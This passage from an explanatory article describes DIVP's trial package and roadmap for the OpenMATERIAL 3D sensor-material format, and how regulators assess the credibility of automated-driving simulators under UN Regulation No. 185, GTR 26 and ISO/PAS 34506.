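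To promote the format, the consortium gives away a trial package with one Odaiba junction, where a car waits for oncoming traffic before turning right. The package contains ten 3D models, 52 material files, and measurement tables for each sensor, with 26 for the camera and 23 for LiDAR but only nine for radar. The 3D shapes are password-protected, so the package better shows how to exchange surface data than how to reuse whole objects freely.

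As of March 2026, only the research edition of DIVP could read the format. The consortium planned to add support to the commercial edition with version 1.1.0 of the format or later. ASAM's members began developing version 1.1.0 in January 2026. Their first priority is light sources, which version 1.0 left out. They also plan to add the thickness of sheets and panels, which is needed to calculate how light bends in glass and how radar waves reflect between layers. Another proposal is to compact and encrypt measurement tables, because large tables slow the simulation and companies may want to keep their data secret.

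### How regulators decide whether to trust a simulator

A file can follow every rule of OpenMATERIAL 3D and still contain a wrong reflectance. A regulator given simulation results as evidence of safety therefore has to judge the simulator's credibility, meaning whether its results are accurate enough for the regulator's decision.

The 2022 standard ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate an automated driving system with scenarios. It helps developers decide which situations to test, but even well-chosen situations are of little use if the simulator models the physics incorrectly.

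The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, has dealt with credibility more directly. Two new sets of UN rules cover automated driving systems: UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can write into their own law. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, both require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose.

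The rules left open how to show this in a consistent way. ISO/PAS 34506:2026, whose publication Highways News reported in November 2026, provides a common method. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. The document sets out qualification at three levels:

- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its developers built it
- the way in which testers use it

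For the road sign, performance would include how closely the simulated reflection matches a real one. Process might include how the developers check a new material before releasing it. Usage might include whether a tester used the sign model only in weather it had been validated for. Qualification can support an application under Regulation No. 185, but the manufacturer must still meet the regulation's requirements.

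DIVP prepared its list of 88 checks before this method appeared. The list is meant to supply the proof of validity that WP.29 expects. In March 2026 the DIVP Consortium was still considering whether to submit the documents to approval authorities and operators of automated vehicles. It was also considering a joint proposal with JAMA in Japan and planned to offer the list to ASAM.

The 88 checks mostly concern performance. The VIVID white paper also covers some of the process. It recommends that developers take a model through DIVP's usual sequence of tests, from the laboratory to the public road, and move on only when it has passed the previous stage. It also recommends validating the model with different measurements from those used to set its parameters, because a model tuned to one set of data will match that set. Usage depends on each test, so DIVP cannot settle it in advance for all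 its customers.

There is no public evidence that any authority or test body has qualified DIVP under ISO/PAS 34506 or accepted its results for an approval under Regulation No. 185. Even with a qualified simulator, regulators would still have to decide what level of safety to require of an automated car. At a workshop that DIVP hosted in Tokyo in November 2025, specialists from Japan, Germany and the United States described similar assessment methods but had not agreed on what that level should be.
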